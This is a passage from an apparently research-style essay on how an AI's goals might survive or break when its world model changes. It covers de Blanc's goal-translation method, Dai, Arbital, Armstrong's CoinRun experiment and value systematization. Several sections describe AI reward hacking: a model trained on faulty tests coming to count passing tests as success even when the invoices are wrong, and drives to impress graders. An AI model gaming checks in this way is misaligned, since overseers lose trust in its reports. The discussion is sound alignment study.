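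Pärnpuu instead classifies changes of ontology by what an agent would need to know to repair its goal. Some changes alter the level of detail. The easiest of these connect each old concept to one new one, as when physicists explained heat by the movement of molecules. A goal about heat should survive that change. Pain is harder because different brain states can produce it in a person and a chimpanzee. But the concept need not split as "mass" did, since an agent that cares about pain can count every state that produces it. Pärnpuu thinks the hardest changes are between theories whose concepts have no logical connection, and includes the move from Newton to Einstein among them.

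Other changes in the thesis concern context, and these are closest to the self-set task. In one example, an agent in the second row of a grid four squares wide has to reach the right-hand end, but can move only left and right. Then the top row turns out to be five squares long. The goal doesn't specify whether reaching the end of the agent's own row is enough. A less convincing example is an agent that drives people to work and then learns how big the universe is. Pärnpuu worries that it might lose interest because each trip now seems to matter so little. But if the value of every outcome shrinks by the same factor, the outcomes keep the same ranking and the agent makes the same choices.

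Philosophers would not all agree on whether "mass" kept its referent when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that Newton's and Einstein's masses are different things, since Newton's is conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy. If so, an agent that wanted Newtonian mass wanted something that does not exist. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2017) argues that a change of theory is likely to change a word's referent only if there are other good candidates similar to the original. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we still conclude that it holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. By contrast, a small change in the description of a mathematical curve picks out a different curve. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) also argues that imprecise scientific terms normally have a definite referent, though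 it allows for exceptions.

Norton's test is useful for drives, but its result is not encouraging for "succeed at the task". In a single coding exercise, that drive had at least five candidate referents, so similar that every honest success satisfied all of them. Another test, from Rivat's *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (2025), is whether one can specify a term's referent within the range of conditions where the old theory is accurate. By that standard, "the task" probably did refer to something during training, but the test doesn't determine which of several candidates that were equally easy to specify it referred to.

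### Problems that look similar

An AI can behave badly in new surroundings for reasons that have nothing to do with its ontology. It helps to write out how a planning agent might rank an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*s*), summed over every state *s* in *O*

As before, *O* is the agent's set of states and *U* is its utility function. *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*.

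Learning an ordinary fact changes *P*. If the AI finds out that the grader runs twelve tests instead of ten, it may change its plans, but it still knows what it is trying to achieve. An ontological crisis replaces *O*, so *U* no longer applies to the states the AI predicts.

When a proxy goal fails in a new setting, *O*, *P* and *U* may all still work correctly. The mouse that walked past the cheese to the corner had a definite goal, though not the one its developers intended. The goal is also definite in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, and it could easily detect that it had met its goal.

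Further training can change *U* itself. If developers retrain a model to prefer short answers, its old drive to write long ones weakens or disappears rather than becoming unclear.

Pärnpuu and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong see a closer connection between ontological crises and failures in new settings. In both, an AI relies on regularities that turn out to be missing, either because it has moved to a new setting or because it has learned that the world was never as it thought. This is a fair description of the cause, but the effects can differ, because an agent with a definite proxy goal has nothing to reinterpret.

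These distinctions are less clear in real neural networks, because the same weights hold both the world model and the drives. A single round of training could change *O*, *P* and *U* together, so that the AI never has to apply an old goal to a new ontology. The clearest crises would therefore occur when an AI learns something by reading or reasoning while its weights stay fixed.

### Agents that would never have a crisis

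Some agents, such as AIXI, are immune to ontological crises because their goals concern only their *percepts*, the inputs they receive. But such goals can't be about anything else. AIXI predicts its inputs with computer programs that could represent the world in almost any way, and Pärnpuu points out that there is no obvious place in their ones and zeros to look for "diamond".

Besides objecting that reward is only a proxy, de Blanc worried that an agent might manipulate an outside reward system, and preferred to write the designers' aim into the agent itself. The immunity also has limits, because de Blanc's analysis assumes that the agent's possible inputs never change and leaves open what happens when someone replaces its sensors. A text-only language model, for example, may have a successor that also takes in sound and video. AIXI receives its reward as an input. In ordinary training,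 a language model's reward goes to the training algorithm instead and does not appear in the text the model reads, so a drive purely about the model's inputs would not be about reward.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a different objection. Suppose designers write an agent's goal and its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, in terms of one ontology. The agent can never abandon that ontology, because it cannot represent anything outside it. As it gathers strange observations, it will either become more and more confused or explain them in the old terms. Its goal will keep applying, though perhaps not to what the designers meant.

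Pärnpuu reports an example of this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment. A machine that wants diamonds, and can conceive only of a world made of atoms, might decide that evidence of smaller particles is an illusion. It would then try to make diamonds in the atomic world it imagined behind the illusion. A trained AI could do something similar by treating every situation as a test that somebody is secretly grading. It would never have an ontological crisis, but it would keep trying to impress graders even when there were none.

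The objection is correct about agents of that design. It less clearly applies to learned drives, since nobody writes down a fixed set of states for a neural network, and the network's concepts can change as it learns. The commenter also thought real AI was unlikely to have that design, and expected that an AI that had been extending its values well to new situations before a crisis would very probably continue to do so.

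### Whether people show that crises are rare

People seem to cope with changes in their world model, as the case of tables and chairs suggested. One LessWrong reader remarked that knowing what apples are made of had never made it hard to eat them. But these examples may be too easy. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers usually pick cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

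Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that we have mostly put the problem off. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, with a world model of coins, furniture and pets. When a prankster replaces this model with particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. People avoid this crash because they never make the replacement. We keep an everyday ontology of ourselves, other people and ordinary matter, and use physics when we need a better prediction. In that ontology, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish means treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. We have never had to work out which arrangements of particles are pains or selves.

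This works while each person has one body and one mind. Dai doubts that it would still work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. A selfish person with a thousand copies would have to decide whether to be selfish for one of them or all of them. AI systems are already closer to that future than we are, since developers routinely run many copies of the same model. An AI with a drive to get a high score for its own work may have to decide whether another copy's work counts as its own.

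One reply to Dai was that our values already apply to the real world, because the world determines our everyday picture of it and we judge that picture. On this view, we could judge any physical situation by working out the everyday picture it produces and then judging that picture. This may well explain why chairs cause no trouble, but the judgment can be no clearer than the everyday picture, which has no settled way to represent two half-merged people.

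Dai and others also disagree about how severe the familiar human cases are. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear example, and Pärnpuu describes a Christian who stops believing but goes on helping the poor for other reasons. Dai considers loss of faith a mild crisis at most, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of people, matter and gods with the number of gods set to zero. One commenter replied that it could be severe for someone who put God's wishes above everything else. Another argued that it is much harder to learn that something you care about is not real than to learn that it is made of smaller parts. That seems right, and the distinction applies to drives too. A grader is still a grader if it turns out to be software, but the shopkeeper in an invented exercise is more like Vulcan, which never existed.

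Dai allows that there may be no good translation. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices and would accept only a principled translation, but evolution put our world models together haphazardly, so there may not be one. Training could leave an AI in the same position, although we don't know whether it would mind an arbitrary choice.

An AI in this position would probably not stop working as Dai's robot did. The robot's program rejects inputs of the wrong type, whereas a neural network produces some output for almost anything it is given. In a list of possible outcomes that Pärnpuu reproduces, Armstrong rates a crisis as low in danger if the AI's goal becomes so scrambled that the AI can no longer affect how well it meets that goal. He gives the highest danger rating to a goal that keeps its old shape with a lot of noise added, because people would find that change difficult to detect.

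## Translating a goal from an old ontology to a new one

An agent that has changed its ontology still has its old goal, and the most direct fix is to translate that goal into the new ontology. For each new state, the agent finds the old state or states most like it and gives the new state their value. De Blanc worked out a procedure of this kind in 2011. Several later proposals have the same form but differ in how the agent should decide which states resemble each other.

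### Matching two models of the world

De Blanc's ontologies are *finite state models*. The world is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. Both the move and the observation can be partly random.

For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ has one column per starting state, which lists the probability of moving to each state. An output matrix *A* also has one column per state, which lists the probability of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old ontology's matrices, and the subscript 1 marks the new ontology's.

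The translation map *φ* runs from new states to old ones, which may seem backwards. But the agent knows what the old states are worth and needs values for the new ones, so for each new state it has to know which old state to look up. The answer can be a mixture, so *φ* gives each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *r*. The translated goal is

*U*′(*s*) = (*U*∘*φ*)(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*r* | *s*) *U*(*r*), summed over every old state *r*

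If *φ* matches a new state 70% to an old state worth 10 and 30% to one worth 0, the new state is worth 7.

De Blanc wants *φ* to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. It should match the models exactly if their structures are identical, and approximately if their structures are nearly identical. To measure this, the procedure also searches for a map in the other direction, written *φ*⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use each model to simulate the other. To predict what action *x* will do in the new ontology, it translates the current state into the old ontology, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back. So *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* should be close to *T*₁ˣ and, in the other direction, *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so *A*₀*φ* should be close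 to *A*₁, and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ to *A*₀.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which tells how badly a probability distribution *q* approximates another distribution *p*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

It is zero if the two are equal, and it grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*. For two matrices, *D* is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The procedure chooses *φ* and *φ*⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

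Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

The agent chooses a translation by how well the two models predict each other, and only then applies it to its goal *U*, which does not appear in this expression.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, then learns that the corridor has five. The agent can move left or right, stays put if it walks into an end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

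The program started from random maps and made repeated small changes that lowered the total, a method called hill-climbing. The best *φ* from ten runs was this, with each column showing how one new square divides among the old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
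| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent valued its four old squares at 0, 0, 0 and 1. This map gives the five new squares values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The agent can see when it is there, which helps.

A slightly different goal translates less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the right, so that its old values were 0, 0, 1 and 0. The same map gives the new squares values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. An agent that can stand anywhere will still choose the fourth square. But if it has to choose between the middle square for certain and a 40% chance of the fourth square, with otherwise nothing of value, it will take the middle square. Nothing in the original goal supports that choice. The agent's favourite square used to be both second from the right and third from the left, but now the fourth square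 is second from the right and the middle square is third from the left. The value of 0.496 reflects the middle square's roughly equal resemblance to two old squares, not uncertainty about any fact about the corridor.

Even this best map gives fairly rough predictions. If the agent steps right from the new second square, it always reaches the new third square. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates the new second square to the old second square, steps right to the old third square, and translates back. *φ*⁻¹ matches the old third square mostly to the new fourth square, so the correct square gets a probability of only 0.28.

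### When several maps fit

The program found several *local optima*, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. De Blanc reports only the best of these, and ten runs may have missed a better one. Two agents with the same old model, new model and goal could therefore get different translated goals only because their searches started from different random numbers.

A longer search would remove this disagreement if one pair of maps were better than all the others, but pairs can tie. For example, an agent might want a hidden switch to be up. Its only action flips the switch, and it can't see the switch. It then adopts a new ontology that also contains a hidden switch with two positions. One map matches up to up and down to down, and another swaps them. Both maps give perfect predictions, so both score zero, but the second reverses the goal. The same thing can happen whenever swapping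 two states of a model changes no transition or observation.

The procedure also has a bias that can change what a drive to get positive feedback is for. Suppose an AI's old model has two states, feedback and no feedback, and the AI sees the word "pass" only in the first. Its new model separates the reviewer's approval from the recorded score, and whether the AI sees "pass" depends on the score. The AI still sees "pass" when the score is high but the reviewer disapproves, so the observation terms in the total push *φ* to match that state to feedback. They also push it to match the state with approval and a low score to no feedback. Whatever the drive was originally for, it becomes a drive for the score, because the score predicts whether the AI sees "pass". De Blanc wanted to avoid goals about signals, but matching models by their predictions can produce one.

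De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also assumes that time passes in equal steps in both models, and that the world has a finite number of states.

### Whether the translated goal is the one the agent wants

One reader of the paper objected that the agent shouldn't need to search for *φ*, since the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limits relative velocities but also includes a rule for combining them. The objection is often right, and knowing how the theories relate would save the agent much work, but it doesn't settle what the old goal was about. Even though relativity explains why Newton's formulas work at low speeds, the agent with the steel balls still has to choose between rest mass and relativistic mass.

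The same reader thought the bigger problem was that *U*∘*φ* could be the wrong goal even if *φ* is right. Suppose an agent believes it lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position by its number. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, with ten inside each of the old ones. The obvious *φ* drops the last digit, so it sends 47 to 4. The translated goal gives every position from 90 to 99 a value of 9, so the agent walks to position 90 and stops, though it presumably wanted to reach the end of the line.

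Someone replied that *φ* can give mixtures, so the translated values need not go up in steps. The corridor example partly supports this. If the agent had valued its four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's map would give the new squares values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with no flat stretch. But the procedure selects maps that predict well, which doesn't guarantee smooth values.

The reader's own solution was to keep each old value only as an average. The values of the ten positions from 40 to 49 must average 4, but they can differ from each other. The goal *U*′(*x*) = (*x* − 4.5)/10 meets this condition and leads the agent to 99. The staircase also meets it, as does a goal whose values fall within each block of ten and jump up at the start of the next. To choose among these goals, the agent needs preferences about goals, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The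 old goal doesn't include such preferences, so a designer would have to add them.

A similar averaging rule appears in recent decision theory. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an agent that has a value for an option *A* and then notices two different ways of carrying it out, worth *u*₁ and *u*₂. If *q* is the probability that *A* would be carried out in the first way, then

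*U*₀(*A*) = E[*q* *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂]

where E is the average over all the conclusions that the agent thinks it might reach. An agent that expected reflection to make *A* look better should value *A* more highly already. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can expect to gain by pausing to refine its values, because it can then choose the better version of *A* instead of taking whichever it happens to get. They give the example of an arborist who is about to divide a rare orange and realises that only the seeds matter for growing more.

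This gives an AI a reason to think about what its drives are for, but it doesn't determine what the AI should conclude. Suppose an AI valued positive feedback at 10, then learned that the feedback is approval half the time and a high score the other half. It could value approval at 20 and the score at 0, or the reverse, and the average would still be 10. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has commitments, which it is making more precise.

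Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, translate between lists of features instead of states. They want to work out a person's values from that person's feedback when an AI understands the situation better than the person does. For a course of events *ξ*, they write *λ*(*ξ*) for how strongly each of the person's features is present and *R* for how much the person values each feature. The total value *G*(*ξ*) is each strength times its value, added up, which they write as ⟨*λ*(*ξ*), *R*⟩. If *λ̂*(*ξ*) lists the features in a richer ontology, a *linear ontology translation* is a matrix *Ψ* such that *Ψλ̂*(*ξ*) = *λ*(*ξ*) for every possible *ξ*. It follows that

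*G*(*ξ*) = ⟨*Ψλ̂*(*ξ*), *R*⟩ = ⟨*λ̂*(*ξ*), *Ψ*ᵀ*R*⟩

so *Ψ*ᵀ*R* gives the value of each new feature. If a shopper values every piece of fruit at 3, and the richer ontology counts apples and pears separately, then *Ψ* adds the two counts together and each apple or pear is worth 3.

Fruit translates easily because the shopper's concept already covers every apple and pear. A concept learned in training may cover much less. If approval and score were always equal during training, feedback equaled *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × score for any weight *w*. After translation, a drive that valued feedback at 10 values approval at 10*w* and the score at 10(1 − *w*), but no training case determines *w*.

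Lang and Forré also show how an extra assumption about a person's values can remove ambiguity without improving the AI's model of the environment. In one example, a robot hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button, and a person who sees only part of the scene gives feedback. If the AI assumes that the person does not care which way round the grid is, the feedback is enough to determine how the person values everything the robot could do. Without that assumption, some ambiguity remains.

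### Finding diamonds in a model with several levels

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, divides the difficulty of building a diamond-making AI into two parts. The first is the *unknown substrate*: the designers may not know what diamonds are made of, since physicists could still find something more fundamental than quarks. The second is the *unknown representation*: even designers who knew all of physics might be unable to find the diamonds in the AI's world model, because they don't know how the AI represents them. The second difficulty is more pressing for a neural network that has learned its own concepts.

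Arbital points out that a diamond-making AI that can conceive only of atoms, and so thinks quarks are impossible, will behave exactly like one that accepts quarks but doesn't care about anything that happens in a world made of them. Observers could not tell from the AI's actions whether it had failed to update its beliefs or failed to translate its goal.

A realistic AI would have a world model with several levels, and think about wings when designing aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building reactors. A goal attached to a high level might then survive new physics, just as people still care about tables after learning what they are made of. But *Embedded Agency* describes translation between levels as a problem in its own right, since models at different levels may seriously contradict each other. The AI may also reorganise its higher levels. According to Arbital, an AI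 can be expected to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. It could reorganise its concepts of "task" and "grader" in the same way.

Arbital suggests ways to find the diamonds again after each change. A program could search the new model for objects with the right structure, each bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. If several things matched, the AI could ask its programmers, though by then it might also be unsure what counts as a programmer. A commenter on the article thought this worry was exaggerated, because whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. That seems right for programmers, whom the AI can keep meeting, but it is less helpful for feedback, because repeating the original training would only produce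 more cases in which approval and score agree.

### What should inherit the old value

A translation can also follow a rule about what an agent ought to value. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives Yudkowsky's version, which is that if *X* turns out to consist of *Y*, the agent should by default feel about *Y* as it felt about *X*. For example, people might want the world to be warm for its own sake, then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should go on preferring warm summers rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth, because warmth was always the motion of particles. One way to apply the rule is to ask what these people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the physics.

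This rule is advice, and an agent could reject it without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky accepts that a person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who valued the motion of particles. The case for the rule therefore depends on the intuitions the person still has, which makes it hard to predict whether an AI with different intuitions would follow it.

The rule gives a clear answer when the new ontology has one obvious counterpart for the old concept, as with the grader that turns out to be software. But if people had valued the "warmth" of both log fires and chilli peppers, and then learned that these were two different physical things, they would have to decide whether to value both or change how they felt about one. An AI that has distinguished approval from score faces the same choice.

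Yudkowsky also considers goals that grew out of a mistake. Scientists once thought that a fluid called caloric carried heat, and someone who loved warmth might have decided that caloric made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person could transfer the feeling to the most similar thing that does, such as electricity, or could return to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and work out again what that liking was about.

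An AI whose drive concerned an invented shopkeeper could translate its goal by returning to an earlier, simpler liking, but it might not have one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. When they begin to doubt this, they have no earlier feeling to return to, so they might accept commands from queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. An AI with a basic drive for its graders' approval might similarly settle for whatever graders remain, or build a better grader.

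### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong's term *model splintering* covers all cases in which the concepts behind a goal break down. In a 2022 interview about the idea (AXRP, episode 18), he gives the example of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought filled space. When they gave it up, they extended the old results into a new framework rather than discarding all the physics that relied on it. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses *concept extrapolation* for extending any concept beyond its original scope, and *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal or a value.

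De Blanc looked for a single best map, whereas Armstrong compares different ways to extend the goal, each of which must agree with the old goal wherever the old concepts applied. Suppose a robot gets reward for counting red objects, and every red object it has seen is a cube. It could extend its goal to counting red things or to counting cubes. The two extensions agree until the robot meets a red egg, when the goal splinters, much as the yellow gem forced a choice between colour and shape. New concepts do no harm while the extensions still agree. The robot can treat a disagreement as a warning and act more cautiously or ask for help. The weak point is that contrived extensions, such as "count every red thing except this egg", also fit all the past cases. The robot has to ignore these and keep the natural ones, but Armstrong does not define "natural" exactly.

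In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on a video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, it mostly ran to the right and ignored the coin.

Their own agent used a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After training on the original levels, it explored 50 of the new ones without reward and compared the images with those from training. From this it produced two hypotheses about its goal, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version, the "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person saw one picture illustrating each hypothesis and chose the coin.

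| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat random moves, so it probably collected most of its coins by accident. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and this is only one game. The test is also easier than an ontological crisis. The coin and the right-hand end were separate things in the images from the start, so the agent had to notice the difference but did not need new concepts. The largest improvement came after a person supplied the answer. An AI reinterpreting its own drive for feedback might have nobody to ask, since its developers never chose between approval and score either. It could pursue both, as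 the prudent agent did, but Arbital advises against pursuing a mixture of possible meanings when the AI could ask its programmers.

The difference between a new case and the old ones does not always show whether a concept still applies. If a machine replaced every molecule in a diamond with its mirror image, the owner would have no reason to mind. If it did the same to a dog, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its body could no longer digest any food on Earth. The change is the same in both cases, but it matters only for the dog because of what people want for dogs. An AI could avoid many such mistakes by staying away from unclear cases, but it would need to know which cases were unclear. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about a class of statistical models. Two models that agree on everything observed so far are guaranteed to agree on new cases only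 under further assumptions that connect the new cases to the old.

### What a trained network does not supply

All of these methods start from a goal that somebody has already stated in known concepts. De Blanc's agent has a number for every square of its corridor, and the designers of the diamond-maker have at least a definition of diamond. Work on how agents change their minds often makes the same assumption. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), for example, models an agent that revises its beliefs about what causes what. Utility is a variable in the agent's model from the start, and the paper considers it reasonable to assume that the agent can always tell how much utility it has.

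A trained network's weights determine what it does, but they don't contain a labelled list of states with a value beside each. The developers can't rely on the reward function they wrote, because the network may have learned a different goal. In CoinRun, they wrote a reward for getting the coin, but the agent ran to the right-hand end of the level. They could try to infer the network's utility function *U* from its behaviour in training, but many goals fit that behaviour equally well, and those goals differ in exactly the cases where the network needs a translation.

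Researchers may be able to recover part of what is missing. Lang and Forré note that their translations resemble *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break down a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Such tools might provide a list of the network's concepts, but not how much it values each one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a way to recover an agent's predictions from its choices, if the agent can pursue whatever goal it is given. The tester repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together, and its choices show which it thinks is more achievable. In de Blanc's notation, this recovers something like *T* but not *U*, because every goal in the test comes from the tester. Before an AI could compute *U*∘*φ* to translate its own drive for positive feedback, it too would have to decide what *U* had been.

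## How an AI with many conflicting drives might reinterpret them

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which had one utility function to translate, Agent-4 has many drives of different strengths, some in conflict, and nobody has given it a procedure for carrying them into a new ontology. Researchers have described several things that could happen to such drives, mostly while writing about other problems. More training could change the AI's concepts without anyone noticing. The AI could replace its drives with a few general principles, find a compromise between them, or leave the question to a successor. All of these could happen to one AI at different times, and each would affect a drive to succeed at the task differently.

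### Training changes what the word covers

Kokotajlo imagines an AI that really follows its developers' written principles, including "Always be honest". The developers then train it on long, difficult tasks, and the graders reward it for finishing them while looking honest on a brief inspection. Strict honesty sometimes lowers its score. Training might remove the principle, or it might keep the principle but loosen the AI's concept of honesty. The AI might then stop considering it dishonest to use a convenient turn of phrase, or to make a claim that it doesn't know for sure is false.

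The concept of success could change in the same way. Suppose that at first the AI counts the sales tax job as a success mainly if the shop's invoices come out right. In a very simplified picture, it scores each attempt like this:

success = *w*₁ × (invoices right) + *w*₂ × (tests pass)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and *w*₁ starts out larger than *w*₂. In 95 of every 100 training tasks, the invoices are right exactly when the tests pass, so these tasks change both weights by the same amount. In the other five, the tests are faulty and the AI is rewarded when they pass, which raises *w*₂ relative to *w*₁. After enough training, the AI will count an attempt as a success if it passes the tests, even if the invoices are wrong.

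The AI still has a drive to "succeed at the task", and in familiar cases it is still fairly clear what that means. The concept never stops applying, so there is no crisis. Kokotajlo adds that the AI might not know anything had changed. If someone pointed out that its behaviour seemed to conflict with its principles, it would interpret the principles to fit the behaviour. It would once have answered differently, but nobody asked at the time, so it has no earlier answer to remember. Developers could look for this kind of drift by giving the same borderline cases to versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

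Training could also resolve the conflict by changing the AI's beliefs instead of the concept. Kokotajlo compares this to an engineer who thinks the US military is unethical, gets a lucrative offer from a defence contractor, and comes to believe that the military is good. The AI might still want correct invoices but come to believe that code which passes the tests always produces them. Its behaviour during training would be the same as if the concept had changed. But if the AI later learned that some tests were faulty, it could correct this belief, and its old drive would then count against the attempts that had exploited those tests.

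The main weakness of this process as a way to give a drive a new referent is that training settles only the kinds of cases it contains. Faulty tests can shift the AI's concept of success towards test results, but they don't settle whether a job that the AI sets itself counts as a task. The process also slows down. Kokotajlo guesses that the first tenth of training changes an AI's goals much more than all the rest. Later, an AI that understands its training may produce whatever the graders want regardless of its goals, so training puts less pressure on those goals to change.

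Concepts might also drift without training. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that Agent-4's copies live through about a decade of shared history in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread among them and change.

Most of the support for this account comes from comparisons with people and companies. OpenAI's o3 may apply a loose standard for what counts as solving a task. That would fit this account, but it wouldn't show that o3 ever had a stricter standard.

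### Many drives become a few principles

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare. A utilitarian who once valued honesty for its own sake might now lie whenever a lie would do more good. The new principle gives answers in cases where the old intuitions conflicted or didn't apply.

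Ngo thinks this process trades simplicity against *conservatism*, which is the wish to keep existing values. He gives no formula, but one way to write the trade-off is that the agent chooses the new values *V* that minimise

*C*(*V*) + *λ* *D*(*V*, *V*₀)

where *V*₀ is its old values, *C* measures how complex the new ones are, *D* measures how far they are from the old ones, and *λ* is how much the agent minds the difference. Nobody knows how to measure *C* or *D* well in a neural network. Ngo points out that comparing the weights before and after would probably not work, since an agent could keep most of its goals but start treating some of them only as means to others.

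If *λ* is low, Agent-4 might replace most of its drives, such as those for writing working code and finding problems quickly, with "solve hard problems". Fixing the sales tax code is then just one example. A task no longer needs a grader, and the AI can set it for itself. If *λ* is high, the AI keeps most of its drives and adds rules for when they clash. Ngo expects AIs to be more conservative than people, because a network has more room and more data than a brain, so it has less need to simplify.

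Ngo argues that a drive to get high reward is simple during training but "underdefined once training stops". He compares this to deciding humanity's future by asking what evolution would have wanted. He therefore expects an AI that keeps simplifying its values to move towards ones that still apply when nobody is giving feedback. Christiano had suggested that an AI could avoid the problem by caring about reward only in attempts that end up in its training data. Ngo replies that this condition is also unclear, since developers might train several versions of the model on different attempts, or the AI's own actions might determine whether they use an attempt. An AI with strong evidence that it wasn't in training would have to work out what would earn reward in a bizarre and improbable world. Ngo likens this to asking someone in a surreal dream what they would do if it were all real.

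If Ngo is right, the lack of a referent leads the AI to give up the readings of "success" that need a grader, because they no longer guide it, and to keep readings about results in the world. But many results could qualify, and an AI will change its values for this reason only if it already cares about having well-defined ones.

Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. An AI that wants resources may come to want only money if it then trains only in settings where money is the one resource. Similarly, an AI trained only on tasks with automatic tests might end up wanting to make tests pass. A drive can also disappear because one principle covers all the AI's other drives, and dropping the drive that doesn't fit makes the AI simpler. Agent-4's drive to impress evaluators seems likely to disappear this way, though it survives in the story.

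Readers of Ngo's essay disagreed about whether an agent would do this. One asked why an agent that wants *X*, *Y* and *Z* would rewrite itself to want *W* merely because *W* sums them up. It could instead use *W* as a shortcut and occasionally check that it was still getting *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Ngo answered that the old values often don't make sense as they stand. Before Darwin, people thought that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but they mixed this idea with theology, and Darwin's theory changed the idea itself.

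Ngo and the reader tested their disagreement on the example of a person who wants a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and then learns what the machine is for. The reader thought that this gave the person no reason to want anything different. Ngo thought it might, because if the gear keeps losing atoms and gaining new ones, there may be no clear line between it and another gear, and it could be simpler to care about whichever gear drives the piston. The reader replied that these were cases of an ontological crisis, or of the person discovering what they had wanted all along, and that Ngo was conflating separate things. The distinction matters less for an AI whose concept of a task has broken down, because both accepted that an agent may have to revise a value when the concept behind it turns out to be faulty.

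Another reader asked why an agent with conflicting values wouldn't act on whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do. An AI could do this indefinitely without deciding what its drives were about. It might also adopt a principle that describes its drives badly. One reader suspected that many self-described utilitarians are really people whose "somewhat confused verbal part" is fighting with the rest of them. Ngo accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

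### The drives bargain

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) treats a trained AI as a collection of drives, which he calls *shards*, each active in certain situations. Each drive makes the AI more likely to choose some plans and less likely to choose others. Bargaining between drives is a metaphor for how the AI tends to choose plans that several strong drives support.

Turner illustrates this with a story about training a robot to want diamonds. The robot starts with concepts learned from a large body of data, including a concept of diamonds. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. They then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. The robot learns new concepts, but its concept of a diamond plays a part in every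 success, so training keeps reinforcing it. He calls this "job security" for the concept. By the end, the robot has several drives concerned with diamonds, a drive for power, and weaker drives for reward and human approval.

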